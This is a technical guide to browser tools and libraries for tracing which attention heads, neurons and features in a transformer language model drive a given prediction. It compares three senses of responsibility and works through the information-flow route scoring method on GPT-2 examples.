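# Interactive tools for finding the attention heads and neurons behind a language model's prediction

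## What the tools trace, and three meanings of "responsible"

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a 2017 design that passes the text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has many small parts that work in parallel, and only some of them matter much for any one prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find those parts and work out what they compute.

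For years this meant writing new code for each experiment. Researchers have since built tools that trace a predicted word back through the model, several of which run in a web browser. Meta's LM Transparency Tool traces the word to the model's own parts. The circuit tracer on Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting models' internals, traces it to learned features, which are patterns of activity that a second trained network picks out. Both tools show what was responsible for the word, but "responsible" has at least three meanings here, and they can point to different parts of the same model.

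### From text to a score for every word

These tools mostly handle decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A lookup table called the embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, each vector has 768 numbers.

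That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. Every component in every layer (an attention head, a feed-forward block or a single neuron in such a block) computes something from the current value and adds the result to the stream. Components never overwrite the stream, so a later one can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

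Attention heads move information between tokens. At a given position, a head compares the current vector with the vector at every position so far and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It passes each of those vectors through a fixed matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head's output at position i is

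head output at i = sum over j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV

where x(j) is the residual-stream vector at position j, a(i, j) is the attention weight and W_OV is the head's matrix. If a head at the end of a sentence puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", it writes there a transformed copy of whatever the stream at "Mary" holds.

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Many recent models use a gated version, where the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first goes through the nonlinear function, but the last step is the same.

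After the final layer, the model normalises the stream, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The model does this at every position, so a prompt of fourteen tokens produces fourteen predictions. A tracing tool starts from one of these predictions, usually the last.

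### Additive updates and the graph

Because every update is an addition, the vector at the top of the stack is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all feed-forward outputs

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix is linear, so it applies to each term separately. Any token's logit is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component.

Normalisation complicates this a little because the rescaling factor depends on all the components at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to treat the factor as a constant for the given input and fold the rest of the operation into neighbouring weights. Every term then gets the same multiplier, so the ranking of components doesn't change.

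The sums also let us draw the computation as a graph. In *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), each node is the state of the residual stream at one position and depth. The edges are the operations that carry information between states: an attention head linking two positions, a feed-forward block, or the residual connection that passes the vector along unchanged. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the nodes are the components, and an edge connects two components when the output of one forms part of the other's input. Both graphs accurately represent the same arithmetic, but a component such as an attention head may be an edge in one tool and a node in another.

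Either way, the full graph is far too big to read. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 feed-forward blocks, for a total of 36,864 neurons. (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models (2026)* also counts neurons as layers times feed-forward width.) Muse Glimmer, a current open model that Meta released in October 2026, has 52 layers with 32 heads each and a feed-forward width of 19,968, according to its technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). That comes to 1,664 heads and 1,038,336 neurons.

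Each attention head and neuron acts separately at every token. On a fourteen-token prompt, GPT-2 Small produces 2,016 head outputs and about half a million neuron activations. Muse Glimmer would produce about 14.5 million neuron activations on a prompt of the same length. Nobody can inspect all of these one by one, so a useful tool has to narrow the search.

### Two test sentences and the terms that go with them

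Much of the evidence about these methods comes from two small tasks, both first worked out in detail on GPT-2 Small.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names so far, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. They generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only names that are a single token.

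Hanna and colleagues studied the greater-than task, in which the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible continuation. The prompt ends after "17" because GPT-2 splits most such years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32". The researchers left out years that GPT-2 stores as one token, such as 1700, since ordinary training text would never have contained the token "17" followed by "00".

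A single logit is a poor measure of how strongly a component favours an answer, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". This cancels out whatever raises both names' logits equally. GPT-2 Small averages a difference of 3.56 on this task, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The greater-than task has many right answers, so Hanna and colleagues instead used the total probability of the years above 32 minus that of the rest.

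Many experiments also use a contrastive prompt, a second prompt changed so that the behaviour is absent or the answer differs. For the name task, this prompt uses three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sam gave a drink to", so no name is the obvious answer. For the greater-than task, it replaces the start year with one ending in 01. A component that normally makes years above 32 more likely will then do the same for nearly all years, and the model's answers get worse.

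The choice of contrast determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that handle the landmark. If the contrast is the same words in Italian, the experiment reveals the parts that store the language, but it may miss the parts that recall the fact because both prompts use them. Good pairs also take work to build, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the practical bottleneck that has kept the search for circuits largely confined to a few standard tasks.

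Activation patching uses the contrast between two prompts. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves a component's activation, then runs it on the other prompt with the saved activation in place of the component's own. The model recomputes everything downstream, and the researcher measures the change in the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The last method is the same operation as patching, so researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

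Much of this work aims to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much to claim for a circuit. Hanna and colleagues look for a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that much of the literature tests only whether the chosen subset is sufficient, not whether it is minimal.

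### Importance, direct effect and causal effect

A component can be responsible for a prediction by making up much of an intermediate vector. We call this importance. Ferrando and Voita score it by how close a component's output is to the sum it contributes to. The score isn't calculated for any particular word in the vocabulary, so a component that does the same job in every English sentence can score very high.

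A component can also be responsible in the sense that its own output raises the answer's score. This direct effect is the output multiplied by the answer's column of the unembedding matrix, or by the difference between two columns when the measure is a logit difference. It can be negative, and it leaves out everything that later layers do with the output.

In the third sense, a component is responsible if altering it and rerunning the rest of the model changes the answer. The size of that change is the component's causal effect. It includes influence that passes through other components, and it depends on what replaces the original activation.

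A toy model shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the residual stream at the last word has just three entries, and ignore the embedding and the normalisation. The first entry is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", and the other two have no bearing on that choice. Four heads write to the stream:

- The generic head marks that a noun should come next, and no later head uses this.
- The copying head copies the name it attends to.
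- The steering head, in an earlier layer, adds a small signal that turns the copying head away from the repeated name.
- The backup head stays silent unless the copying head's output is missing.

| Head | Output | Importance in the final vector | Direct effect on the logit difference | Fall in the logit difference after setting the head to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | (0, 8, 0) | 67% | 0 | 0 |
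| Copying | (3, 0, 0) | 25% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Steering | (0, 0, 1) | 8% | 0 | 6 |
| Backup | (0, 0, 0) | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The final vector is (3, 8, 1), so the model scores "Mary" 3 higher than "John". Each measure ranks a different head first. The generic head contributes most of the vector but doesn't affect the choice of name. The copying head supplies the entire difference between the names, but removing it lowers that difference by only 0.9, because the backup head then writes 2.1. Removing the steering head's signal has the largest effect on the answer. The copying head then attends to "John" and writes −3, so the model scores "John" 3 higher than "Mary".

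All three kinds of head have counterparts in GPT-2 Small. On the name task, Ferrando and Voita found heads that appear in nearly every route their method extracts but are missing from the circuit of Wang and colleagues. These heads no longer appear after subtracting the results for the three-name prompts. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the right name to the output, but removing all of them together reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated. They also found heads that work mainly by changing where the copying heads attend. The size of the backup in the toy model is realistic too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the replacement recovered about 0.7 of the lost boost.

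Causal effect comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "responsible". Lincroft and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that observe a model's internal state, which show what the model represents, from methods that intervene, which show what it uses. But a small causal effect doesn't prove that a component did nothing. Someone who relied on ablation alone would rank the copying head far below the steering head and could easily miss that the copying head writes the answer.

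The amount of computation required also matters. A single run of the model gives both importance and direct effect. Measuring causal effects exactly, one component at a time, takes a further run for each component. For one prompt, that means 144 further runs for the heads of GPT-2 Small and more than a million for the neurons of Muse Glimmer.

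## Choosing a tool and setting it up

The current tools differ in which of these three measures they report and in how they divide the model into parts. The LM Transparency Tool scores the importance of attention heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons for one prediction. InTraVisTo scores whole blocks and also lets the user alter them. The circuit tracer on Neuronpedia computes direct effects between learned features rather than between heads or neurons. CircuitKIT, a Python library, measures or estimates causal effects, usually over many pairs of prompts. TransformerLens and NNsight are general programming libraries that researchers use to write their own experiments.

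BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, draws attention weights as lines between words. LM-Debugger (2022) lists the tokens that feed-forward updates promote and lets the user switch those updates on or off. VISIT (2023) draws the model's computation as a flow graph and labels the nodes with vocabulary tokens. None of these older browser tools identifies the part of the computation that mattered for a given prediction. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues built *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) to do that.

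### The LM Transparency Tool

The user chooses a model, types a prompt or picks a stored one, and runs it. The screen shows a graph with a column of circles for each token. Each circle is the token's residual stream after an attention or feed-forward block, so there are two per layer. GPT-2 Small has 336 circles for the fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John. Green lines between columns represent attention, and purple squares represent feed-forward blocks. The tool draws only the lines and squares whose importance exceeds a threshold, which the user can raise to thin out the graph. The tool finds this remaining graph, called the information-flow route, by working backwards from the chosen prediction.

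| Click on | What appears |
|---|---|
| The triangle above a token | The route behind the model's prediction at that position |
| A circle | The vocabulary tokens that best match the stream at that point, and the tokens that the preceding block promoted or suppressed |
| A green line | The head most responsible for that connection, with the importance of the other heads |
| A head | Its attention map, its contribution map, and the tokens it promotes or suppresses |
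| A purple square | The neurons that contributed most to the block's output |
| A neuron | The tokens it promotes or suppresses |

A head's attention map and contribution map can look quite different. Attention weights always sum to one, even for a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whereas the entries in the contribution map sum to the head's importance at that step. Suppose a head has an importance of 10% and puts a weight of 0.7 on the first token and 0.3 on "Mary". If the vector it brings from the first token is close to zero, the contributions might be 1% from the first token and 9% from "Mary", and a user who looked only at the attention map would mistake the first token for the main source.

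The tool also ranks neurons by contribution, whereas many earlier tools ranked them by activation. A strongly active neuron with a short output vector can add less to the residual stream than a weakly active neuron with a long one.

The interface is a web page built with Streamlit, a Python framework for data applications. Streamlit has no component for this kind of graph, so Tufanov and colleagues wrote one with the JavaScript libraries D3 and React. Hugging Face's transformers library supplies the model and tokenizer, and TransformerLens captures the activations. The tool runs the model once and saves the residual stream, the output of every block and head, and the neuron activations. It computes the vocabulary projections and the scores within a layer only when the user clicks on something.

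Installation takes a few commands. According to Facebook Research's *LLM Transparency Tool*, the simplest way is to build and start a Docker container, which serves the page on port 7860. The alternative is to create a Conda environment, install the package, build the page's JavaScript with Yarn, and start Streamlit with the path to a JSON configuration file.

That file lists the available models, the default model, a file of example prompts and the maximum prompt length. The sample configuration sets the maximum to 100 characters, which is enough for the 58-character Mary and John sentence but not a much longer one. The user sets the threshold and the numerical precision on the page itself.

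A researcher with hundreds of prompts can call the same code from Python instead of using the page. The script wraps the model in the class `TransformerLensTransparentLlm`, runs it on a list of sentences, and passes the model and a threshold to `build_full_graph`, which returns the route as a graph object.

At release the tool offered GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, the latter two being model families from Meta. Adding another model takes one of three amounts of work:

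- If TransformerLens already supports the model, the user adds its name to the JSON file.
- For a fine-tuned version of a supported model, the user adds the official name together with the location of the weights.
- For anything else, the user has to write a new version of an interface class, `TransparentLlm`, that tells the tool where to find each activation, and then change the Streamlit code to use it.

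Tufanov and colleagues tested models of up to 30 billion parameters on a single machine and warn that models spread over several machines might not work. The tool can load weights in 16-bit formats, which take two bytes per parameter, so a 30-billion-parameter model needs about 60 GB for the weights alone. Muse Glimmer is right at the limit of what they tested. It also came out more than two years after the tool, so you would probably have to write the interface class to run it.

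The tool's main drawback is its age. Facebook's *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024) runs in the browser on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but its configuration dates from February 2024, though Facebook updated the build file that October. Tufanov and colleagues call the tool open-source, but its CC BY-NC 4.0 licence forbids commercial use.

### InTraVisTo

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) is a newer browser tool that also lets users intervene in the model. It is designed for people who don't program. Its first view is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the vocabulary token that best matches the model's state at that point. The second view is a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows how much one block contributes to the next.

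To decode a state, the tool has to multiply it by some matrix that links vectors to tokens. In GPT-2 the input and output matrices are the same, but in Mistral and Llama models they can differ, and early layers are easier to read with the input matrix. InTraVisTo therefore blends the two by default. At layer l of L it uses

decoder = (1 − l/L) · input matrix + (l/L) · output matrix

so a state halfway up gets an equal mix.

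By default, the widths in the Sankey diagram come from the lengths of vectors. The share credited to an attention block is

attention share = length of attention output / (length of attention output + length of the stream before it)

This takes little compute, but it ignores direction. An output of length 3 added to a stream of length 10 gets 3/13, or 23%, whether it lengthens the stream to 13 or shortens it to 7. The diagram also averages attention over all the heads in a layer, so it can't single out a head, and it treats each feed-forward block as one unit.

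Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an error by Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked the model to reverse 13843234, and it answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. In the grid, they found that the feed-forward block in the fourth-last layer was pushing towards "8" at the position where the model wrote "3". In the Sankey diagram, that block carried 1.7% of the flow, compared with at least 1.8% for the other blocks in the layer. They suggest that the model had computed the right digit but failed to pass it to later layers, though a gap of 0.1 percentage points is weak evidence for that.

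They then tested the idea by injecting the missing digit. If e_old and e_new are the vectors for two tokens, each scaled to length 1, the tool changes a state h to

new h = h + (h · e_old) · (e_new − e_old)

The dot product h · e_old measures how much of the old token's direction the state contains. If it is 4, the tool removes 4 units of "3" and adds 4 units of "8". After the injection, the model wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order and an extra 3 on the end. The edit shows that the state at that point can control the digit, but not that the model needed the faint "8" a few layers earlier, because the model hadn't produced the injected vector itself.

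### Neuronpedia and its circuit tracer

Neuronpedia is a website and requires no installation. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme developed its circuit tracer with Decode Research, which runs the site, and released it in May 2025. The user enters a prompt and gets an attribution graph, whose nodes are learned features, input tokens and candidate output words. The features come from transcoders, which are networks trained to approximate the output of the model's feed-forward blocks.

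The tracer therefore works only on models for which somebody has trained transcoders. The library behind it, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), lists versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma-2 2B (2 billion parameters) fits on the 15 GB graphics processors of Colab, Google's online notebook service. The library can set any feature to a chosen value and rerun the model. On the website, users can do this for Gemma-2 2B by pinning a feature and pressing "Steer".

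The documentation cites a repository under Decode Research's name, but version 0.5.0 on PyPI, the standard Python package index, comes from another developer's fork. Anyone who wants the original should install it from the Decode repository.

Standard attribution graphs have no nodes for attention heads. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs that include learned attention features, but only for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia also has HeadVis, a viewer for the heads themselves that Luger, Kamath and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*HeadVis*, 2026). By June it covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). The page for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (Neuronpedia, *Llama3.3-70B-IT*) can rank heads by, for instance, how strongly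 they attend to the previous token. In November the site added pages for 8.6 million individual neurons in nine models.

Neuronpedia's pages describe what a head or neuron does across a large body of text, but they don't show whether it mattered for a given prompt. They are most useful after another tool has identified a head or neuron in a model that Neuronpedia covers.

The site is in active development. In August 2026, Lin released the engine that runs its circuit tracing and steering (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic describes the HeadVis code in its *headvis* repository as an unmaintained reference implementation.

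### TransformerLens and NNsight

The browser tools offer a fixed set of views. For other analyses, such as patching one head at one token and measuring the change in a logit difference over 500 prompts, researchers usually write code.

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022, loads a model, runs it, and returns every internal activation under a standard name. Users can also attach functions that edit or replace any of these activations during the run. GPT-2 Small runs without a graphics card. Up to version 2, developers had to rewrite each new architecture inside the library, so support lagged behind new models. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the replacement, which wraps Hugging Face's own version of the model in a common interface. The new system launched in April 2026 with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Development has continued since then,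 and *NeuronScope MCP Server*, a command-line tool built on the library, installs version 3.6.0, according to its page.

The upgrade can change the values a researcher measures. The old loader folded the normalisation weights into neighbouring matrices and centred some of the model's other weights. The new one leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Both versions of the model give the same probabilities and logit differences, because centring the unembedding matrix shifts every logit by the same amount. But single logits and intermediate vectors can differ, so someone comparing a head's output with an older result should check which loader produced each.

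Larson plans to remove the old loader in the next major version, but several other tools depend on it. *circuit-tracer* uses it by default, CircuitKIT uses the 2.x series, and the LM Transparency Tool predates the new loader. A separate Python environment for each tool avoids most conflicts.

*nnsight* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks. The user writes a block of ordinary Python that reads or changes the model's internal values, and the library runs each line when the model reaches that point. In a few lines, the user can set the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero, save the residual stream six layers later, and look at the new prediction. The library uses the layer names from each model's own code, so a script for GPT-2 needs changes to work on Llama.

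NNsight's main advantage is that it can run models remotely. With one added argument and an access key, the same code runs on NDIF, a shared research service that hosts models too large for the user's own machine. The developers published version 0.8.4 in November 2026.

### CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT, which Lexsi Labs released in July 2026, automates the search for a circuit. It offers thirteen search algorithms through one interface, and a user can load a model, run an algorithm and test the result in four lines of Python. Ten of the algorithms are variants of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component instead of patching them one at a time. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the thirteen on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven only on GPT-2 with the name task.

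Running time varies widely with the algorithm and the model. On GPT-2 Small with the name task, the recommended algorithm, EAP-IG, took 87 seconds, including two checks of the result. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and reruns the model after each, took 3,322 seconds (about 55 minutes). EAP-IG took about six minutes on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Eleven of the algorithms require pairs of contrastive prompts. CircuitKIT can build these from a spreadsheet and a template, or by swapping names and other words in the user's own sentences. Both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens because the algorithms compare activations position by position. In a test with 334 rows of harmless and harmful requests, the tool discarded 69 pairs that didn't line up. Before the search starts, it can also grade a dataset green, yellow or red, based on checks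 such as whether the model gets enough of the answers right. The other two algorithms, IBCircuit and CD-T, need only the original prompts.

Two settings can easily mislead a new user. The first is `mlp_hook`, which matters when the library scores single neurons instead of whole heads and feed-forward blocks. By default, a feed-forward "neuron" means one entry of the residual stream, and the user must set `mlp_hook` to `post_act` to score neurons in the usual sense. The second is sparsity, the fraction of components to discard. Most of the published examples use 0.3, which leaves 70% of the model in the "circuit". In Llama-3.2-1B that means 371 of 528 heads and blocks, which is far too many to inspect. Anyone who wants a shortlist should sort by score or set a much higher sparsity.

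CircuitKIT can show its results in a stand-alone web page with a slider for hiding weak connections, or in a browser dashboard that, like the LM Transparency Tool, is built with Streamlit. It also has six checks on a circuit and modules that prune, edit or steer the model. Its licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audit, but commercial use requires a separate licence.

### The tools side by side

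| Tool | Units shown | Contrastive prompt needed? | Can the user intervene? | Model sizes | Hardware | Licence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Transparency Tool | Heads, feed-forward blocks, neurons | No | No | Tested up to 30B | One machine, with or without a GPU | Non-commercial (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Demo online; last recorded updates in 2024 |
| InTraVisTo | Whole attention and feed-forward blocks | No | Yes, by injecting tokens | 7B in the published example | Browser demo or own machine | Open source | Released in 2025 |
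| Neuronpedia's circuit tracer | Learned features | No | Yes; on the website, for Gemma-2 2B | 270M to 27B | Browser, or a 15 GB GPU for Gemma-2 2B | Open source; MIT for the site | Active |
| TransformerLens | Any component | Only for patching between prompts | Yes | Whatever fits in memory | Ordinary processor for GPT-2 Small | Open source | Active; 3.0 released in April |
| NNsight | Any internal value | Only for patching between prompts | Yes | Whatever fits, or larger models through NDIF | Laptop or remote server | Open source | Active; 0.8.4 released in November |
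| CircuitKIT | Heads, feed-forward blocks, neurons | For 11 of 13 algorithms | Yes | Tested from 124M to 4B | Own machine; minutes for GPT-2 Small | Source-available; commercial use needs a separate licence | New; 1.0.0 released in July |

Decode is the source for the MIT licence on Neuronpedia's code and data.

### Which tool to start with

All of these tools read vectors from inside the model, so they require its weights or at least access to its activations. NDIF and Neuronpedia run models remotely, so users don't need their own hardware, but these services can only run models whose weights they have. None of the tools can trace a prediction by a model that outsiders can reach only through a service that returns text. In that case, the user can study an open model instead or ask the developer for access.

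The LM Transparency Tool is the best choice for a first look at one prompt, if it supports the model. It needs no second prompt, and a user can go from the whole route to single heads and neurons in a few clicks. GPT-2 Small with the Mary and John sentence is a good first test because researchers have already worked out which heads matter there. InTraVisTo is better for changing a state and seeing what happens without writing code. For a recent model that neither tool can load, a user can write a short script in TransformerLens or NNsight, or use NNsight's remote service if the model is too big for their machine.

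For a specific behaviour, such as choosing the right name or a later year, CircuitKIT with EAP-IG is the quickest way to get a ranked list of heads and blocks if matched prompts are available. These are only candidates, so the user should still patch or ablate the top few, either in CircuitKIT or in one of the programming libraries. Companies need a separate licence before using CircuitKIT commercially.

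A single head or feed-forward block may handle many unrelated things, so a researcher who finds that a block in layer 20 mattered still won't know whether the model was using the idea "Texas" or the idea "capital city". For questions about specific concepts like these, the circuit tracer on Neuronpedia is the natural choice, provided that the model has transcoders. If it doesn't, switching to a supported model such as Gemma-2 2B is usually easier than training new transcoders.

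## Extracting the information-flow route behind a prediction

The LM Transparency Tool displays a graph produced by a procedure that Ferrando and Voita designed. The procedure is mostly addition and subtraction, so a reader can check by hand why one connection gets a high score and another gets none, and can see where the scores mislead.

### Tracing backwards from one vector

The procedure of Ferrando and Voita has five steps:

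1. Run the model once on the prompt and save its internal values.
2. Start at the last residual-stream vector above the token whose prediction you want to explain.
3. List the terms that add up to this vector and give each a score between 0 and 1.
4. Keep every connection whose score exceeds a threshold, written τ (tau), along with the earlier vector it comes from.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of those earlier vectors, down to the token embeddings.

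For the Mary and John sentence in GPT-2 Small, the trace starts at the final "to", after layer 12. The residual stream vector there is the sum of the output of the layer's feed-forward block and the stream before that block. If both terms pass the threshold, the block joins the route and the trace moves down to the stream before it.

That next vector has many more terms. Each of the layer's 12 heads can contribute one term from each of the 14 positions, and the stream from the layer below adds one more, for a total of 12 × 14 + 1 = 169. If the terms from "Mary" contribute enough, the stream at "Mary" after layer 11 joins the route, and the trace continues from both "Mary" and "to".

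The procedure never visits a vector that no surviving connection leads to, so it excludes large parts of the model early. This can considerably reduce the number of connections it has to examine. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,022,103 connections in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads reading 100 tokens. The same counting method gives 14,493 for GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John sentence.

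### Scoring a term by its distance from the sum

Suppose the vector y is the sum of the terms z₁ to z_m. The score depends on how close each term is to y:

proximity(z, y) = max(−‖z − y‖₁ + ‖y‖₁, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / sum over k of proximity(z_k, y)

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so ‖z − y‖₁ is the Manhattan distance between z and y. A term identical to y has the highest possible proximity, ‖y‖₁, and a term no closer to y than the zero vector has a proximity of zero. The second formula turns the proximities into shares that sum to one.

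If the three terms are z₁ = (3, 1), z₂ = (1, 0) and z₃ = (0, −0.5), their sum is y = (4, 0.5), so ‖y‖₁ = 4.5.

| Term | z − y | Distance | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (3, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 | 0.75 |
| z₂ = (1, 0) | (−3, −0.5) | 3.5 | 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 | 0.25 |
| z₃ = (0, −0.5) | (−4, −1) | 5 | 4.5 − 5 is negative, so 0 | 0 |

Removing z₃ can change the prediction even though its importance is zero. Without it, the sum becomes (4, 1), so the second entry doubles from 0.5 to 1. If a token's column in the unembedding matrix is (0, 2), and we ignore normalisation, that token's logit rises from 1 to 2. This makes it about 2.7 times as probable relative to any token whose logit doesn't change.

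Splitting the score into entries shows why. Each entry of a term adds its full size to the term's score if it has the same sign as the sum's entry and is no larger in magnitude, and subtracts its full size if it has the opposite sign. If it has the same sign but is larger in magnitude, it adds 2|y| − |z|, which shrinks as the term's entry grows and becomes negative once that entry is more than twice the sum's. In the example, z₁'s first entry adds 3 to its score and its second adds nothing, because the second entry is 1 and the sum's is only 0.5.

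### From heads to connections

A head's output is already a sum over positions, so it splits easily. In the notation of the first section, the term that head h brings from position j to position i is

term(h, j) = a_h(i, j) · f_h(x(j)), where f_h(x) = x · L · W_OV

Here L stands for the normalisation that the model applies before the head reads the stream.

GPT-2's version subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset β. As with the final normalisation, Ferrando and Voita treat σ as a constant, which leaves a fixed matrix and an offset:

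LN(x) = x · L + β

With the actual σ, the formula gives exactly what the head added, apart from the part due to β, which f leaves out. The simplification matters only if someone changes x(j), because σ would then change too.

The graph draws one connection per pair of positions, not one per head. Its score is therefore the sum of the importances of all the heads' terms between those two positions. The connection from a position to itself also includes the residual connection. Here is an invented case with two heads and three positions:

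| | From "Mary" | From "John" | From "to" itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 12% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Head 2 | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Residual connection | none | none | 70% |
| Total for the connection | 14% | 3.5% | 82.5% |

At τ = 0.04 the trace continues to "Mary" and stays at "to", but drops "John". At τ = 0.03, "John" survives.

The order of thresholding and adding up the heads can affect which connections remain. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita first removed every single-head term below τ, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and then added up the heads. At τ = 0.03, this order removes both terms from "John", and therefore the connection. "Mary" keeps one term, which rises from 12% to 12.9%. They noticed no significant differences between the two orders, but anyone who reimplements the method should report which one they use.

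### Where the score came from

The proximity score comes from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced as a method for ranking input words in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). Earlier work had scored a term by its Euclidean length. They objected that length ignores direction, which is informative because the vectors that come out of attention blocks tend to point much the same way, while the terms that make them up are more spread out. They also pointed out that a few entries in these vectors are abnormally large. Euclidean length lets those entries dominate because it squares every entry, and summing absolute values instead reduces the problem.

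To test the change, they deleted the top-ranked words from short sentences and measured how far a classifier's confidence in its original answer fell. For BERT, a 2018 Google model, the drop on a sentiment task was 0.134 with lengths, 0.300 with Euclidean distance from the sum, and 0.317 with the absolute-value distance. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing lengths with distances. But they tested only sentence classifiers, and only the ranking of words, not of heads or neurons.

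More recent tests on text-generating models found the opposite. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for small subgraphs that reproduce the model's whole output distribution. A similarity-based score correlated poorly with that goal, so they ranked connections by the sum of the absolute values of their entries. A later paper by Kervadec and colleagues compared several scores directly, and those based on size generally beat those based on alignment with the sum.

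The three-vector example suggests a reason. Scored by size, the terms get 4, 1 and 0.5, so z₃ receives 9% of the credit instead of none. A subgraph needs z₃ to get the second entry right. Still, their version of proximity shifted all the values up by the size of the lowest one, whereas the original sets negative values to zero. The shift gives some credit to terms that the original formula excludes.

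I therefore expect proximity to be better for describing what a vector mostly consists of, and size to be better for finding a subgraph that can run on its own. A researcher writing their own code can compute both rankings from the same saved activations and look at where they differ.

### The case for scoring without intervening

Unlike activation patching, the route method needs only one run and no second prompt, which made it about a hundred times faster than ACDC in Ferrando and Voita's comparison. It can also trace any prediction in any text, including the many for which nobody has a good contrastive prompt, such as a comma in the middle of a news story.

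Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the choice of contrasting prompt. Routes include components that patching misses because they do the same thing in both prompts. A researcher who wants only the task-specific part can extract a route for each prompt and compare the two.

Their last argument is that a method that removes nothing can't trigger self-repair, where later components compensate for one that the researcher has removed. This is true, and it avoids the error in the toy model, where ablation made the copying head look unimportant. But the route also can't show that a backup component could have taken over.

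I think the paper goes too far in claiming that the method finds all the components that contributed to a prediction. In the example above, z₃ contributed but scored zero.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both methods together. According to the study, routes have the advantage of not needing matched prompts, but the disadvantage of yielding more generic components and larger circuits.

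### Choosing the threshold

Ferrando and Voita used τ = 0.04 for their example graphs of the name and year sentences, 0.03 to count how often each head in GPT-2 Small appeared in a route, and 0.01 for Llama 2.

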